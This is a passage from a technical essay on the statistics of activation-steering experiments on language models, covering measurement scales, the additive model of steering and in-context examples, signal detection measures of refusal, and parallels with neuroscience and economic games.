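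The rule also applies when the smallest effect is the average effect of steering. In the crossover example above, steering raised the refusal rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points. Measured as ratios, however, steering halved one rate and multiplied the other by 1.33, which is a decrease on average. The interaction in that experiment holds on both scales, but whether steering increased refusals overall depends on the scale.

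Garcia-Marques and colleagues therefore advise researchers who expect an interaction to keep at least one of the average effects small. If steering raises every refusal rate by 40 points, a crossover is almost impossible to see. One remedy is to equalise the groups at one point before comparing them at another, which Wagenmakers and colleagues call matching. For example, an experimenter comparing forgetting in older and younger people would first adjust study time so that everyone recalls about half the list after an hour. For steering, the experimenter could add an instruction that brings the steered model's refusals of harmless requests back to 10%, then check whether it still refuses more than 60% of harmful ones. Because the instruction may itself change how much refusals depend on harm, the result would apply to steering and the instruction together.

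### A model in which steering only shifts log-odds

The most detailed evidence that steering can act as a pure shift in log-odds comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They combined steering with in-context learning, in which the prompt contains examples of a behaviour and the language model continues the pattern. Their account uses Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds of a hypothesis. In logarithms, it is a sum:

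log of the updated odds = log of the prior odds + log of the strength of the evidence

Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in the prompt add evidence about whether the model should answer as a particular persona, while steering changes the prior odds that it should.

Each part rests on an assumption. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. Earlier work had found that each further example helps language models less, so Bigelow and colleagues raise *N* to a power smaller than one. For steering, they assume that the persona corresponds to a direction in the activations and that its log-odds rise in a straight line along that direction. Adding the vector at strength *m* then adds the same amount to the log-odds for every prompt. Putting the parts together gives

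log-odds of the persona's answer = *a* × *m* + *b* + *γ* × *N*¹⁻ᵅ

where *b* represents the prior odds without steering, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, and *γ* and *α* determine how evidence accumulates. No term multiplies *m* by *N*. According to this equation, steering never changes how much the log-odds depend on the examples.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five persona datasets: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each contains 1,000 questions that ask whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona's answer is "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the other half. The prompts contained 0 to 128 examples of in-character answers. For each of the 725 combinations of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, the researchers averaged the probability of the persona's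 answer over 100 random sequences of examples. They fitted the four constants to these averages, leaving out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicting the averages for those.

The held-out predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The correlation was almost the same for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.98), Gemma-2-9B (0.97) and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B (0.98). It was 0.96 in a different task, where the examples taught the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, and 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to display, such as an interest in science.

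The equation also predicts how many examples it takes before the persona's answer becomes more likely than the alternative. Bigelow and colleagues call this the crossover point, which has nothing to do with a crossover interaction. It occurs where the log-odds equal zero:

*N*¹⁻ᵅ = −(*a* × *m* + *b*) / *γ*

With invented values of *a* = 1, *b* = −4, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, the switch takes 16 examples without steering, 9 at strength +1 and 25 at strength −1. The predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and at 0.91 in Qwen. This matters for safety because a long series of examples can lead a model into behaviour that its training suppressed, and the equation estimates how much sooner steering makes this happen.

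The same equation produces strong interactions when effects are measured in probability. With 16 examples, steering of +1 raises the probability of the persona's answer from 0.50 to 0.73, but with no examples, it rises only from 0.02 to 0.05. Bigelow and colleagues describe steering and examples as interacting to create a boundary between regions of behaviour, although their equation contains no interaction between the two in log-odds.

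### What the good fit leaves open

A direct test would compare the equation with one that has an extra term:

log-odds = *a* × *m* + *b* + *γ* × *N*¹⁻ᵅ + *δ* × *m* × *N*¹⁻ᵅ

If *δ* is not zero, steering changes the weight of the examples. Bigelow and colleagues report no such comparison, and a high correlation cannot replace it, because an interaction can matter a great deal while accounting for little of the total variation. For example, an additive model fitted to the log-odds of Llama's four refusal rates for prompts about crime, with and without steering, would explain 98% of their variation, a correlation of 0.99. Yet the dependence on harm fell by almost a third, from 4.10 to 2.80. Predicting hundreds of held-out averages is a much harder test than fitting four numbers, but a high correlation there could also hide an interaction. Most of the held-out strengths also lay between strengths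 used in the fit, where a smooth curve is likely to predict well even if the equation is slightly wrong.

*Model Hypnosis* (2026) includes the kind of check that is missing. It finds that small cues in a prompt, such as which animals appear in a list, have largely additive effects on log-odds. It then uses all eight combinations of three two-way choices to measure how much of the variation comes from single cues, from pairs and from all three together. An experimenter could treat steering as one of the cues and report its share of the variation in the same way, along with the size of *δ*.

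Fitting to averages can also hide steering that strengthens the effect of the examples on some questions and weakens it on others. In the persona datasets, a vector that favoured "Yes" regardless of the question would make the persona's answer more likely on half the questions and less likely on the other half, and these changes would largely cancel in the average.

Averaging over prompts can also create an interaction that no single prompt has. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are −3 for every harmless request, while harmful requests are split between −3 (the model fails to detect the harm) and +3 (it detects the harm). Suppose also that steering adds exactly 2 to the log-odds for every request.

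| | Average refusal rate, harmless | Average refusal rate, harmful | Difference in log-odds of the average rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 4.7% | 50.0% | 3.0 |
| With steering | 26.9% | 63.1% | 1.5 |

The dependence on harm appears to halve, although steering moved every request by the same amount. Taking the log-odds of each prompt before averaging gives a difference of 3.0 in both rows. The log-odds calculated above from Kasliwal and colleagues' refusal rates have the same weakness, because those rates are averages over many prompts. The fall in Llama's dependence from 4.10 to 2.80 might shrink or vanish if we could compare the prompts one by one.

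The additive equation also holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, it held between about −3 and 3 on the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism datasets, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. At larger strengths, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 0.5, even after a very long series of examples. Strong steering therefore raises a low probability to about one half when there are no examples, and lowers a high probability to about one half when there are 128. This is a crossover, so it counts as a change in dependence on any scale. But it probably happened because the steering damaged the model so badly that it could no longer use the prompt, which shows that crossovers are limited as evidence.

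### Is log-odds the right scale or one choice among several?

One reason to use log-odds is that they equal the difference between two tokens' scores before the model's last step turns those scores into probabilities. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures the effect of steering on this difference. Working in log-odds undoes the known curve relating scores to probabilities, a correction that psychologists studying memory can seldom make.

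Theory also gives some support for comparing effects in log-odds. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which steering changes each token's score linearly with strength. Steering at strength *α* then multiplies each token's probability by e^(*α* × *M*), where *M* is a fixed number for that token, and a rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one again. In this model, the log-odds between two tokens therefore change linearly with strength, and by the same amount for every prompt.

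Research on combining weight edits has adopted a similar standard. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) studies what happens when two sets of weight changes, each from training on a different task, are added to one model. To predict the result if the two did not interact, it adds up the token scores:

scores with both = scores with the first + scores with the second − scores with neither

It converts the scores to probabilities only after adding them, then measures how far the real model departs from the prediction. Adding probabilities instead could give impossible values. If each change alone raised a probability from 0.2 to 0.7, the prediction for both would be 1.2.

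Log-odds may not be the one correct scale, because they undo only the last nonlinear step. Most steering is applied in a middle layer, and the layers after it are nonlinear too. Garcia-Marques and colleagues illustrate this problem with an invented 5-kilometre race. Registering early and running with a friend each add a fixed number of training runs per week, but each extra run improves speed by less than the one before. The friend takes 5 minutes off the time of a late registrant, who goes from two runs to three, but only 1 minute off the time of an early one, who goes from four to five. The interaction appears even though a stopwatch measures the time perfectly, because the relationship between training and speed is nonlinear. In a language model, the effects of steering and harm could likewise add together in layer 13 and still interact in log-odds because of a nonlinear step in layer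 20.

Wagenmakers and colleagues go further and ask "what exactly is the proper scale?" Psychologists can replace reaction times with the speed at which a person gathers evidence, but that speed may depend on the firing of neurons, which depends on chemistry, and each level has its own scale. They also reject the idea that tidier-looking results make the logit transformation, which converts proportions to log-odds, a privileged choice. Results may be additive in log-odds and still show an interaction on another reasonable scale, such as the speed of gathering evidence. They suggest, among other things, checking whether a result holds on several plausible scales, including log-odds and *d*′, the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory.

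The log-odds of refusing can compare refusal with everything else the model might write, or with one particular alternative. Xu and colleagues compare it with one alternative and separately track the total probability of those two answers. If strong steering makes a model write nonsense, that total falls sharply, while the log-odds between the two answers may hardly change. Comparing refusal with everything else would combine these two changes in one number.

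The right scale depends on the claim. For a claim about how many harmful requests a deployed system will refuse, percentage points are the right units because each refusal counts the same. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept claims about interactions in the observed rates and object only to extending them to the process behind those rates. For a claim about a single-token decision across different baselines, log-odds are the better default because they prevent the last step of the computation from creating an interaction. Neither scale can show how steering and the input combine inside the network.

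### Outcomes that do not fit the regression

Researchers who choose a regression model also choose a scale, sometimes without noticing. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, simulated yes-or-no outcomes from two inputs that added together in log-odds and did not interact. They then fitted an ordinary linear regression, which measures effects in probability. The regression produced false interactions at about the expected rate when the outcome occurred about half the time, but far too often when it occurred around 88% of the time.

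The algebra shows where they come from. Let *C* = β₀ + β₁*S* + β₂*X* be the log-odds, with no interaction between *S* and *X*. Near the middle of its range, the probability is approximately

1/2 + *C*/4 − *C*³/48

Multiplying out *C*³ produces the term −(1/8) × β₀β₁β₂ × *S* × *X*. A linear regression has no cubic term, so this term appears as an interaction. Its size grows with the baseline, β₀, which researchers often shift on purpose in steering experiments.

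A larger sample makes false positives more likely, because it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Robust standard errors, a common remedy for irregular data, do not help either, because they correct the estimate's uncertainty but not its value. In Domingue and colleagues' simulations, logistic regression, which works in log-odds, kept false positives at the intended 5%. They also cite a study of depression in which genetic risk and trauma interacted significantly in a linear model but not in a logistic one.

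These results are "false" only as claims about log-odds. The linear regression correctly shows that the effects differ in percentage points, but this difference doesn't prove that one input changes the influence of the other in general.

When an experimenter can read the probability of each answer, the regression in the previous section avoids the problem by using log-odds as its outcome. When only the sampled decisions are available, logistic regression is the natural replacement. Other outcomes need other models:

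- **Counts**, such as the number of warnings in a reply, usually call for Poisson regression, which assumes that effects multiply. A linear model will tend to find an interaction whenever both inputs have an effect.
- **Amounts with a limit**, such as a gift that cannot fall below $0 or exceed $100, can pile up at the limit. A Tobit model estimates what the amounts would have been without it. Ignoring even a modest pile-up can create an interaction.
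- **Ratings**, such as a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, may have unequal steps. Domingue and colleagues suggest ordinal models, which use only the order of the scores, but warn that this problem is hard to detect and has no general cure.

### A test that does not assume a particular curve

It is sometimes possible to rule out every order-preserving scale at once, even without a crossover. The monotonic linear model assumes only that

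rate = *F*(effect of steering + effect of the input)

where *F* can be any curve that always rises. If no choice of *F* and no choice of effects can reproduce the results, then the interaction is not removable.

Loftus describes one way to check this, called double cancellation, which needs at least three levels of each factor. The percentages below come from Loftus's example, with the rows and columns relabelled as steering strengths and levels of harm.

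| | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 0 | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Strength 1 | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Strength 2 | 50% | 70% | 90% |

More steering always raises refusals here, and so does more harm, so there is no crossover. Now suppose that the two effects simply add on some hidden scale, with *s* for the contribution of each strength and *h* for that of each level of harm. Because 70% is greater than 65%, and 45% is greater than 35%,

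*s*₂ + *h*(medium) > *s*₁ + *h*(high)

*s*₁ + *h*(low) > *s*₀ + *h*(medium)

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

*s*₂ + *h*(low) > *s*₀ + *h*(high)

The refusal rate for low harm at strength 2 should therefore be higher than the rate for high harm at strength 0. It is lower (50% versus 55%), so no order-preserving scale can make the effects additive. If the rate for high harm at strength 0 were 40%, the results would pass this test, and a suitable order-preserving scale could remove the interaction.

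Observed rates are noisy, so a 5-point gap might be due to chance. The experimenter can find the additive pattern that comes closest to the observed rates under any rising curve, simulate many experiments from it, and count how often they fit as badly as the real one. If they rarely do, the data are evidence against all removable explanations at once. The test misses many genuine changes because *F* can be any rising curve. Passing it shows only that some scale would make the effects additive, and that scale may be neither percentage points nor log-odds.

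If each request has only a harmless and a harmful version, adding steering strengths cannot rule out a removable interaction unless there is a crossover. The test therefore needs requests with at least three levels of harm, for example a household task, a petty theft and an armed robbery. Garcia-Marques and colleagues do recommend adding levels to just one factor, since a difference in the shape of two lines can make a purely additive explanation implausible. This argument is weaker because it relies on judging which shapes are plausible.

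### Reporting the result

A report should give the rate in every condition so that readers can try other scales. It should also give the difference in differences, with its uncertainty, in both percentage points and log-odds. If the experimenter has a probability for each prompt, they should calculate log-odds for each prompt rather than from the average rates.

A crossover supports the strongest claim, provided that there is clear evidence that the two effects have opposite signs and the steered model still works normally. A failure of double cancellation supports a similar claim. If there is no crossover but both scales show a change in the same direction, researchers can report that dependence changed on those two scales. If the scales give conflicting results, researchers should report both without drawing an overall conclusion. For the steered Llama model, that means reporting that the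 gap between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts grew from 41 to 60 percentage points but shrank from 4.1 to 2.8 in log-odds, without saying that steering made the model more or less sensitive to harm.

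## Separating a moved threshold from altered sensitivity

Two models can have similar accuracy but make different kinds of mistakes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models call an external tool when a request needs one and refrain when it does not. The average of the accuracies on the two kinds of request was 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it for most requests. The models distinguished the two kinds of request about equally well and differed mainly in how readily they called the tool.

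Steering might move the threshold, so that a model refuses at a lower level of harm, or alter sensitivity, so that refusals rise more or less sharply as harm increases. It might also make some answers random. Two refusal rates, one for harmless requests and one for harmful ones, are not enough to tell all three effects apart.

### Fitting a response curve

With requests at many levels of harm, the experimenter can fit a curve to the refusal rates:

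P(refuse) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*x* − *τ*)))

Here *x* is the level of harm. The location *τ*, or threshold, is the level at which the refusal rate is halfway between the floor and the ceiling. The slope *a* determines how steeply the rate rises around that point. Psychologists call this curve a psychometric function. They usually call the floor the guess rate and the gap between the ceiling and 100% the lapse rate.

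A lower *τ* means milder harm is enough to trigger a refusal. A change in *a* alters how much each step in harm affects refusal, and so how strongly the decision depends on harm. A higher floor means the model refuses some requests for reasons unrelated to harm, and a lower ceiling means it fails to refuse some requests however harmful they are.

The invented model below has a threshold of 5 and a slope of 1 before steering. In the last row, 40% of its answers are now random, with both options equally likely.

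| Version | Harm 0 | Harm 2 | Harm 4 | Harm 6 | Harm 8 | Harm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Threshold lowered to 3 | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Slope halved | 8% | 18% | 38% | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| 40% of answers random | 20% | 23% | 36% | 64% | 77% | 80% |

If the experimenter tests only levels 4 and 6, all three interventions appear to make refusals depend less on harm, because the gap in refusal rates falls from 46 percentage points to 22, 24 or 28. In log-odds, the gap stays at 2.0 under the lowered threshold, which shows that this intervention has not reduced the dependence on harm. But log-odds do not separate the halved slope (1.0) from random answering (1.1). That difference only becomes obvious at levels 0 and 10, where refusal rates are still close to 0% and 100% with the halved slope but not with random answering.

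The choice of stimulus levels therefore depends on which rival explanations the experimenter wants to test. *ALINE* (2025) describes a method for choosing what data to collect next. When the aim was to measure the threshold and slope, the method concentrated test stimuli near the estimated threshold. The paper treats the threshold and slope as generally easier to estimate than the guess and lapse rates. An experimenter who wants to rule out random answering also needs extreme cases, such as requests for a bread recipe and for help with a murder.

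A moved threshold and a changed slope can occur together. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the curve in log-odds is the straight line *a* × *x* − *a* × *τ*. If steering raises the slope *a* from 1 to 1.25 and leaves the constant −*a* × *τ* at −5, the threshold *τ* moves from 5 to 4, even though the model is no more likely to refuse when harm is zero. The experimenter should fit the data with a common slope for the steered and unsteered model, then with separate slopes, and check whether the fit with separate slopes predicts new answers better.

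Equal steps on the harm scale should also represent equal differences in harm. If the step from 2 to 4 represents a larger increase in harm than the step from 6 to 8, moving the threshold down the scale will make the curve look steeper. Experiments with gambles or gifts have an advantage here because money has natural units. For harm, the experimenter could collect ratings from people who do not see the model's answers, and check whether the conclusion holds when the levels are spaced differently.

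"Slope" has another meaning in steering research. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as the slope of a line relating the log-odds of an answer to steering strength. A steep line means that the vector has a strong effect on the average prompt, but it doesn't measure the slope *a*, which relates the decision to the input.

### Damage that looks like a lost dependence

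If steering makes a share *r* of answers random, and a share *q* of those random answers are refusals, then

new refusal rate = (1 − *r*) × old refusal rate + *r* × *q*

The term *r* × *q* is the same for harmless and harmful requests, so the gap between their refusal rates is multiplied by 1 − *r*. The first section's invented model refuses 10% of harmless and 60% of harmful requests. Replacing half its answers with coin flips would change those rates to 30% and 55%, reducing the dependence on harm from 50 points to 25. The effect of anything else in the prompt, such as an instruction to discuss only billing, would also halve, so a smaller response to harm is weak evidence that steering acted on harm in particular.

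Strong steering causes this sort of damage. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that weak steering barely affected a model's replies, while strong steering produced nonsense or repetition. Near the strength chosen for the experiments, replies tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. An average over such replies behaves much like the formula above, where *r* is the share of derailed replies. If the scorer counts nonsense as "not a refusal", the damage will appear as a lower ceiling.

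Steering can damage a model without making it answer at random. If the model partly loses the ability to read its prompt, every input might have a smaller effect on the log-odds, which would lower the slope without raising the floor. We can't distinguish this from a loss of sensitivity to harm specifically by looking at the curve for harm alone, but we can by using the second input factor described earlier.

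Comparing the steering vector with control directions also helps, but matching their lengths may not make the comparison fair. A random vector of the same length often has too little effect to do much damage. Dong and colleagues therefore also strengthened random vectors until they disturbed a model's answers as much as the steering vector did. These stronger vectors either left the threshold where it was or made the model give the same answer to everything.

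### Sensitivity and criterion

When there are only two kinds of request, harmless and harmful, signal detection theory can separate a model's readiness to refuse from its ability to tell the two kinds apart. The theory assumes that each request produces some evidence for refusing, and that the model refuses when this evidence exceeds a cutoff. It also assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of request, with a higher mean for harmful ones.

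Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. If *H* and *FA* are the rates of each, then

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

*c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*FA*))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity *d*′ (d-prime) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion *c* is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive *c* means the model is biased against refusing.

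| Version | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10% | 60% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Steered, 28/83 | 28% | 83% | 1.54 | −0.19 |
| Steered, 10/90 | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Steered, 35/50 | 35% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.19 |

In the 28/83 version, only the criterion moved. The model refuses more harmful and harmless requests, but it distinguishes between them no better than before, even though the gap between the two refusal rates grew from 50 to 55 percentage points. Sensitivity rose in the 10/90 version and fell sharply in the 35/50 version.

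The criterion can change even when the cutoff stays in the same place relative to harmless requests. In the 10/90 version, the criterion fell from 0.51 to 0, although the model still refuses 10% of harmless requests. The criterion is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moved because the curve for harmful requests shifted away from the curve for harmless ones.

A change in *d*′ also doesn't always mean that harm has a different effect on the evidence. *d*′ is a distance divided by a spread, so it has the same weakness as the correlations discussed earlier. If harm had the same effect but the evidence became 40% less variable, sensitivity would rise from 1.53 to 2.56. Randomness can also lower sensitivity. We would see the 35/50 version if 70% of the answers became random and 46% of those random answers were refusals. So *d*′ can distinguish a moved criterion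 from other changes, but not a targeted change in sensitivity from a general one.

### Checking the equal-variance assumption

These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally among harmless and harmful requests. That may well be false, for instance if the harmful requests include both blatant and subtle ones. If *s* is the spread for harmful requests divided by the spread for harmless ones, and *μ* is the distance between the two averages in units of the harmless spread, then

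z(*H*) = *μ*/*s* + z(*FA*)/*s*

When *s* is not 1, moving the cutoff changes *d*′ even though the two curves stay where they are.

This could matter for the results Kasliwal and colleagues reported for prompts about crime. Their refusal rates imply that steering lowered Llama's *d*′ from 2.06 to 1.69. But if the evidence varied 1.3 times as much among harmful prompts as among harmless ones, moving the cutoff alone would produce exactly the same rates. For Gemma, where *d*′ fell from 1.81 to 0.83, the ratio would have to be about 1.6. The weight edit raised Llama's *d*′ to 2.92, and a moved cutoff could account for that only if the evidence varied about a quarter as much among harmful prompts as among harmless ones. The evidence that the edit changed Llama's sensitivity is therefore stronger than the evidence that steering did.

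Measuring refusal at several confidence levels can test the equal-variance assumption. The experimenter asks the model to rate how sure it is that it should refuse, perhaps from 1 to 6, or reads the probability of refusal directly. Counting only ratings of 6 as refusals gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, counting 5 and 6 gives another, and so on. Plotting z(*H*) against z(*FA*) for each pair should give a straight line with a slope of 1/*s*, and a slope of 1 supports the equal-variance formula. If steering only moves the cutoff, the points for the steered and unsteered models should lie on the same line. If unequal variance explains the Llama results, the slope without steering should be about 0.77, but there are too few published refusal rates to check this.

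The area under the curve (AUC) is a related measure that does not assume bell curves. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request receives a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Adding a constant to every log-odds does not change the AUC, but neither does multiplying every log-odds by 1.4, so a stable AUC is compatible with a steeper response to harm.

### The precedent in neuroscience

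Neuroscientists have run experiments of this kind on monkeys since around 1990. They had found neurons that respond to particular visual features, but later stages of the brain may not use the information those neurons carry. One way to test whether they do is to alter the neurons' activity and see whether the animal's judgements change. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews this approach for the visual cortex.

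*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the classic experiments, which Salzman, Britten and Newsome also published separately. Monkeys watched moving dots and reported the direction of motion by looking towards one of two lights. The experimenters varied the strength of the motion by changing the percentage of dots that moved together; the rest appeared at random. They placed an electrode in brain area MT, where neighbouring neurons respond most to the same direction of motion. On a random half of the trials, they passed a weak current through the electrode for as long as the dots were visible.

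They then plotted how often the monkey chose the neurons' preferred direction against the strength of the motion, with negative values for motion the other way. Stimulation moved the curve sideways, which was equivalent to adding 7.7% more dots moving in the preferred direction in one experiment and 20.1% in another. Stimulation had a significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it moved choices towards the preferred direction.

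The analysis used logistic regression to measure how far the curve moved. Testing whether the slope changed requires a further comparison, like the one in *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*. Monkeys judged which way a cylinder was rotating, and the researchers varied a depth cue that made the direction more or less clear. They fitted one pair of curves to the stimulated and unstimulated trials that could differ only in location, and another pair that could differ in both location and slope. For one monkey, the shift was 0.42 on a scale where the clearest cylinders were at −1 and 1. This was about two-thirds of the fitted curve's standard deviation, so it was large compared with the animal's own uncertainty.

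The size of a threshold shift can depend on other conditions, such as the available reward. *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* reports that, in the same kind of task, stimulation moved the curve by the equivalent of 0.027 degrees of the depth cue when the reward was small and 0.019 degrees when it was large. The fits required the curves to have the same slope with and without stimulation, so the result concerns only their location. Similarly, a steering vector could shift a model's threshold less under one system prompt than another while leaving its sensitivity to harm unchanged.

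A sideways shift could mean that stimulation added to the evidence of motion or that it made the monkey favour one light. Newsome and colleagues had several reasons to prefer the first explanation. The direction of the eye movement varied widely between experiments and had no systematic relation to the direction of motion. Moving the dots to a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover greatly weakened or eliminated the effect. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) later found that stimulation also sped up decisions in favour of the preferred direction and slowed decisions against it. Similarly, a steering vector that lowers the threshold for refusal could make requests register as more harmful or make the model readier to refuse whatever it reads.

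The same laboratory's lesion experiments are a good model for ruling out general damage. After the researchers injected a toxin into part of MT on one side of the brain, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction reliably. On the same day, it judged motion normally on the other side of its visual field, and it could still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes in the affected part. These comparisons made it unlikely that the monkey was inattentive or had lost interest in the liquid reward.

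Too much electrical current, like too much steering, can turn a specific effect into a general one. *Single pulse electrical stimulation in white matter modulates iEEG visual responses* describes earlier work in which low current in visual area MT biased judgements of motion, while higher current impaired performance instead.

### Response curves in steered language models

Dong and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of this kind on language models. Each of their 1,880 main questions describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is wise. They gave the situation a whole number *v*, with 0 as the goal, and the tool a number *t* for the direction and size of its effect. The evidence in favour of acting is how much closer the tool brings the situation to the goal:

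evidence = |*v*| − |*v* + *t*|

A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores 2 in a very dry room (*v* = −2) and −2 in a dangerously wet one (*v* = 3). A rule computes the scores, which run from −3 to 3, so the scale is the same for every model.

Dong and colleagues fitted a curve with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 to each of 44 models. The slope *a* generally rose with model size within a family, as one would expect if it measured an ability. But the curve did not describe the answers very well. The rate of "Yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side, and a simple step predicted new answers just as well. In 9 of the 21 models whose thresholds they could estimate well, the rate never reached one half, even for the most helpful actions, so the fitted threshold marks a crossing that does not occur in the data. With a free ceiling, the same answers would probably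 look less like a high threshold and more like a low ceiling. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely only on the sign and rank of the thresholds.

Dong and colleagues built a steering vector from each model's own "Yes" and "No" answers and tested it on 600 requests, half of which needed a tool. The criterion, *c*, moved towards calling the tool in all five models. In Mistral-Small-24B, *c* fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and the share of requests on which the model called the tool rose from 37% to 55%. In three of the five models, the shift was at least three times as large as the effect of random vectors of the same length. When they tried sixteen models, eleven moved significantly towards calling the tool, but only four passed both control tests.

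This is evidence of a moved threshold, but the method partly guaranteed the result. The steering strength used for each model was the one that moved the criterion furthest while keeping *d*′ within 25% of its original value. That rule still allowed steering to reduce a *d*′ of 1.53 to 1.15, and it excluded any strengths that reduced sensitivity further. The experiment shows that steering can move the criterion without a large change in sensitivity, but not that it usually does.

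A second experiment measured the slope more directly. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, so that the steering's effect was stored in the weights, and tested the trained models on new questions.

| Model | Threshold before | Threshold after imitating steered copy | Slope before | Slope after imitating steered copy | Slope after training on correct answers |
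|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 |
| gemma-3-12b | 2.17 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 |

The thresholds fell a long way, but no slope changed significantly. Because a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the slope stayed the same, Dong and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a change larger than a chosen size. For Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, the test ruled out a change in slope larger than 0.12 in either direction. It was inconclusive for the other two models, and the estimated drop for Mistral-Small-24B is more than a quarter of the original slope. As a check on the method, the last column shows that the same questions can detect a steeper slope when training produces one.

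Part of the threshold shift was a preference for the word "Yes". When Dong and colleagues reworded their own questions so that "No" meant acting, most of the shift on those questions changed sign. But the shift also appeared on two tests without yes-or-no answers, where in both models they checked it was larger than a simple preference for "Yes" could explain.

Two results from earlier sections also look like moved thresholds. A fear vector added a roughly fixed amount to the gain that Tak and colleagues' model required. In the additive belief model, steering changes the number of examples needed to switch an answer.

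A steering vector meant to shift an average can also change the spread around it. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match the curve's average and spread. They then steered the model from an average of 300 towards one of 700. Halfway there, the predictions had a much wider spread than the original 100. The activations for different averages lie along a curved path, and a straight steering vector leaves it. Steering along the path kept the spread much closer to its original value. These were predictions rather than decisions, but if steering widened the spread of evidence for refusal in the same way, it would lower *d*′ without changing how much harm shifts that evidence on average.

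Varying the steering strength between prompts creates a different problem. In one condition, Cho's study of words such as "some" and "warm" sorted the items into five grades and steered each grade with a different strength. Any gradation across items in such a condition may come from the assigned strengths rather than from the model's response to the words.

### Fitted preferences in economic games

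Economists often describe choices with a few fitted parameters, which can serve the same purpose as the slope and location of a curve. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, did this for the dictator game. If the model offers a share *p* of the money, they assume that the value of the offer is

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − *α* × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *β* × max(2*p* − 1, 0)

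The first term is the share the model keeps. The parameter *α* is the penalty for keeping more than half, and *β* is the penalty for keeping less than half. A third parameter measures how noisy the choices are. Estimating all three distinguishes a stronger response to inequality from more erratic behaviour, which an average offer cannot do.

For offers below one half, *v* changes by 2*α* − 1 for each unit of *p*. The best offer is therefore zero if *α* is below 0.5 and an even split if it is above 0.5 (provided *β* is positive). Converted from logarithms, the estimates of *α* are about 1.5 for Phi 4 and 0.2 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 0.4 in an analysis of human experiments. Because the best offer jumps at *α* = 0.5, a small change in *α* can greatly alter one model's offers, while a large change leaves another's almost the same.

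Cook and colleagues built a vector that contrasts self-interest with fairness. Steering with it moved offers towards zero in one direction and towards an even split in the other. But they fitted the three parameters only to unsteered offers. A lower *α* is a reasonable explanation for offers that pile up at zero, since extra noise would scatter them. A preference for answering "0" is also a reasonable explanation, and refitting the parameters at each steering strength would not rule it out unless the game also varied what a zero offer means.

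Their other task comes closer to a response curve under steering. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit each day and must accept or reject a job at a stated wage. Cook and colleagues presented a range of wages and fitted the wage at which the model switches from rejecting to accepting, along with the acceptance rates below and above it. This is the curve described earlier with a vertical slope, and the two acceptance rates are its floor and ceiling. They used the switching wage to calculate a discount factor, which measures how much the model appears to value future income.

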